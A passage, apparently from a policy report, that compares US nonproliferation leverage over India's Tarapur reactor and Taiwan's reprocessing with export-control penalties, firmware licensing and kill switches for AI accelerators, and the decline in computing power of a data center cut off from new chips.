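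India did not take it, and surprised the Americans by offering to continue IAEA safeguards. It later bought fuel for Tarapur from China and Russia. In December 2009 the old spent fuel was still piled up at the station (Varadarajan 2009, *Ghost of Tarapur haunts reprocessing agreement with U.S.*). An Indian official complained that India could neither reprocess it nor return it to the United States (India Environment Portal, *India should have right to reprocess spent fuel*).

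India thus never conceded that the US consent right had survived, but for at least 16 years it acted as if the right still applied. The United States kept the Tarapur plutonium out of weapons but did not stop India from building them. India gave up little militarily by holding back, since by Milhollin's estimate three other reactors free of safeguards could already make enough plutonium for about 15 bombs a year.

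### Loans and other pressure

The United States also had financial leverage over India. In the mid-1980s, India still owed $45.8 million on the Tarapur loan. If India reprocessed spent fuel without consent, Washington could demand immediate repayment, and failure to pay would put India in default on all its American development loans. Washington could then suspend $248 million in current aid and call in about $2.4 billion in loans.

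Milhollin doubted that withholding American aid would work. India received about $2 billion a year in aid from all sources, so it could manage without the American share. Its repayments to the United States also exceeded the new money coming in, and India might have stopped making them. He preferred threatening to block sales of fighter-engine technology and computers, including a supercomputer India wanted. But he rated the chances of such a campaign as "not very great", because Canada and the Soviet Union would have had to join it.

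### Taiwan's reprocessing work

Canada, which had supplied CIRUS, sold Taiwan a similar reactor in 1969, and it became Taiwan's main research reactor. Its operator, the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, had close ties to the military. In the early 1970s the United States pressed Taiwan to give up a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company. The institute kept working toward reprocessing on a smaller scale.

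After reports in 1976 that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised to stop all such work. The Carter administration wanted more than a promise, and in 1977 it had Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, shut the reactor down for a time and hand over its small stock of separated plutonium.

Even so, by 1987 the institute was building new cells in which it could have extracted plutonium. The United States knew because Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was a CIA informant. He left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then demanded that Taiwan end the project, and within weeks Taiwan agreed to do so and to close the reactor permanently.

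The United States could not have based such broad demands on the reactor's origin, since a Canadian company had supplied it. Taiwan gave way because the United States was its main source of weapons and its only plausible protector against China, even after breaking off formal relations in 1979. All six of Taiwan's power reactors were also American, and they generated a large share of its electricity. In 2012 Varnum still thought Taiwan had no viable alternative to nuclear cooperation with the United States.

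The United States had a much stronger legal claim at Tarapur, where it had sold both the reactors and the fuel, yet it got far more of what it wanted in Taiwan. A refusal seems to hold when the recipient badly needs something only the supplier can provide and believes the supplier would really withhold it. India could find other sellers and was prepared to accept serious consequences to keep its nuclear options open. Two cases cannot prove a rule, and timing also differed. The United States learned of Taiwan's work in 1987, before there was any plutonium to dispute, while in 1974 it was responding to a bomb India had already exploded. Taiwan's dependence also did not stop it from trying again after its first promise, so the United States needed an informant as well as influence.

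### Penalties for chip companies

The first remedy for chips is to revoke a license, which stops future deliveries. For conduct that was never licensed, BIS can fine a company up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Renting 10,000 accelerators for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $175 million. If BIS counted that rent as the value of the transaction, it could fine the Johor operator up to $350 million. Willful violators can also go to prison for up to 20 years, but only if they can be brought before a US court.

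A *denial order* is more severe. It bars a company from dealing in anything subject to US export rules, and bars everyone else from supplying it with such goods or servicing those it has. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without a hearing and then renew it. In April 2018 it imposed a seven-year order on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran. ZTE's products depended on American chips and software, and within a month the company announced that its main operations had ceased. It got the order lifted in July by paying $1 billion, putting another $400 million in escrow, replacing its board and accepting American compliance monitors. President Trump had intervened on ZTE's behalf after an appeal from China's leader, so the episode also showed that a penalty can become part of a wider bargain.

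The Entity List works more slowly. Suppliers need a license to sell a listed company anything subject to US rules, and BIS usually denies it, but the company may keep what it already has. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. It lost access to the best foreign chip factories, then invested in Chinese replacements.

ZTE needed new American parts every day, but a data center can run for years on chips it already has, so withholding spare parts would take effect slowly. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year recorded at one American computing center, 9,777 of the 10,000 chips in Johor would still work after five years. Chips may fail more often at larger sites. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. Even if every such fault destroyed a chip, about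 6,200 of the 10,000 would still work after five years. Withholding software would also take effect slowly, because the operator could keep using the versions it had.

One US rule, General Prohibition Ten, does apply to installed chips. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, service or use an item subject to US rules while knowing that someone has violated those rules in connection with it. If the Johor operator broke the November 2026 rule, a bank or repair contractor that knew and kept financing or servicing the chips could also face penalties. This could cut the data center off from commercial partners, but the chips would keep running if the operator were willing to accept that.

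### Chips that need a license to run

A reactor needs regular refueling, so its fuel supplier can respond to a breach by withholding the next shipment. India's Tarapur plant, for example, had to replace about a quarter of its fuel every 18 months. An AI chip needs only electricity and cooling to keep running, but *hardware licensing* would also require its license to be renewed regularly.

James Petrie set out one design in 2024. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would let it run at full speed only with a valid license. A licensing authority would issue each license for one particular chip and sign it cryptographically. The license would allow a fixed amount of computing, which the chip would count down. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner installed a new license. The owner could load the license from a file, so the chip would not need an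 internet connection.

A *kill switch* is a remote command that disables a chip. An owner could defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network, but a licensed chip would stop once its allowance ran out, even if disconnected.

The length of the license would limit how large an unapproved training run could be. In 30 days, the 10,000 accelerators in Johor provide 7.2 million chip-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model. A one-month license would therefore leave more than enough time for an unapproved run of that size, while a one-week license would allow only 1.7 million chip-hours, too few to complete it.

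Many of the components needed for firmware licensing already exist. Recent accelerators have secret keys and can check that their firmware is genuine, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. But nobody has used licensing to enforce export controls on accelerators, or shown that it would withstand an attack by a government with the chips in its own laboratories. Older chips would also need a firmware update, which an owner planning to break the rules would not install. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found firmware licensing in three and kill switches in four.

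Nvidia's experience with restricting its chips is discouraging. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 outsiders had found a way to bypass the limit completely. A licensing system for accelerators would be better protected, but the people trying to break it would have far more money than cryptocurrency miners.

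### Nvidia and the kill switch

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected kill switches and back doors. He argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually find. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages it encrypted. A researcher soon found a serious flaw, and the government dropped the plan.

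Licensing would carry similar risks. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and someone who blocked its renewals could shut down hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong. Designers could reduce these risks by requiring several signatures and making unlicensed chips run slowly rather than stop. Reber's argument is stronger against a hidden remote command than against a license disclosed to buyers in advance. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose both, since customers would rather buy chips that nobody else can turn off.

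On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking. About two weeks earlier, the company had said it expected to resume selling the chip in China. Despite Nvidia's denials, Chinese authorities reportedly later discouraged companies from buying it. They may have wanted to promote Chinese chips anyway, but the talk of tracking in Washington gave them a reason to cite.

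Buyers elsewhere would have reason to worry even if the technology were perfectly secure. An Emirati data center that needed a new US license every week would depend on Washington's goodwill in every dispute, including those unrelated to AI. A treaty could limit the reasons for refusing renewal, but the United States could still break it.

### How fast a cut-off data center falls behind

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock of it loses only about 0.3 percent in a century. The United States therefore could not have waited for India's plutonium to become useless. AI accelerators, by contrast, lose much of their value within a few years because newer ones are much faster.

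Suppose two data centers each start with 10,000 new chips. The first replaces its oldest 2,500 every year with the latest model. The second is under a US ban and gets nothing, and 0.45 percent of its chips fail each year. If each year's model is 50 percent faster than the last, their computing power, measured in chips of the starting model, develops as follows:

| Years after the ban | Supplied data center | Cut-off data center | Cut-off center's share of the supplied one |
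|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 percent |
| 1 | 11,250 | 9,955 | 88 percent |
| 2 | 14,375 | 9,910 | 69 percent |
| 3 | 20,313 | 9,866 | 49 percent |
| 4 | 30,469 | 9,821 | 32 percent |
| 5 | 45,703 | 9,777 | 21 percent |

The assumed rate is somewhat cautious. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 is about seven times as fast as its A100 of 2020 on 16-bit numbers, a gain of 64 percent a year. But some chips might get through despite a ban, and the data center that was cut off could buy Chinese ones.

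The ban would hurt a commercial operator well before the third year. Customers would expect lower rents for older chips, which also use more electricity for the same work. An operator that hopes to stay in business therefore has good reason to obey, as does a host government that wants a computing industry.

The threat is much weaker against someone who wants to train a single model. The cut-off center falls behind its competitor, but it can still do nearly everything it could do on the first day. If its 10,000 chips were H100s, they would need less than 12 days to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek V3's final training run used. At the end of a 290-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the center would still have roughly nine-tenths of its competitor's computing power.

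The penalty may also not affect the company that gained most from the breach. In the Johor example, the Malaysian operator would lose its supply of new chips, but the Shanghai company would already have copied the finished model to China.
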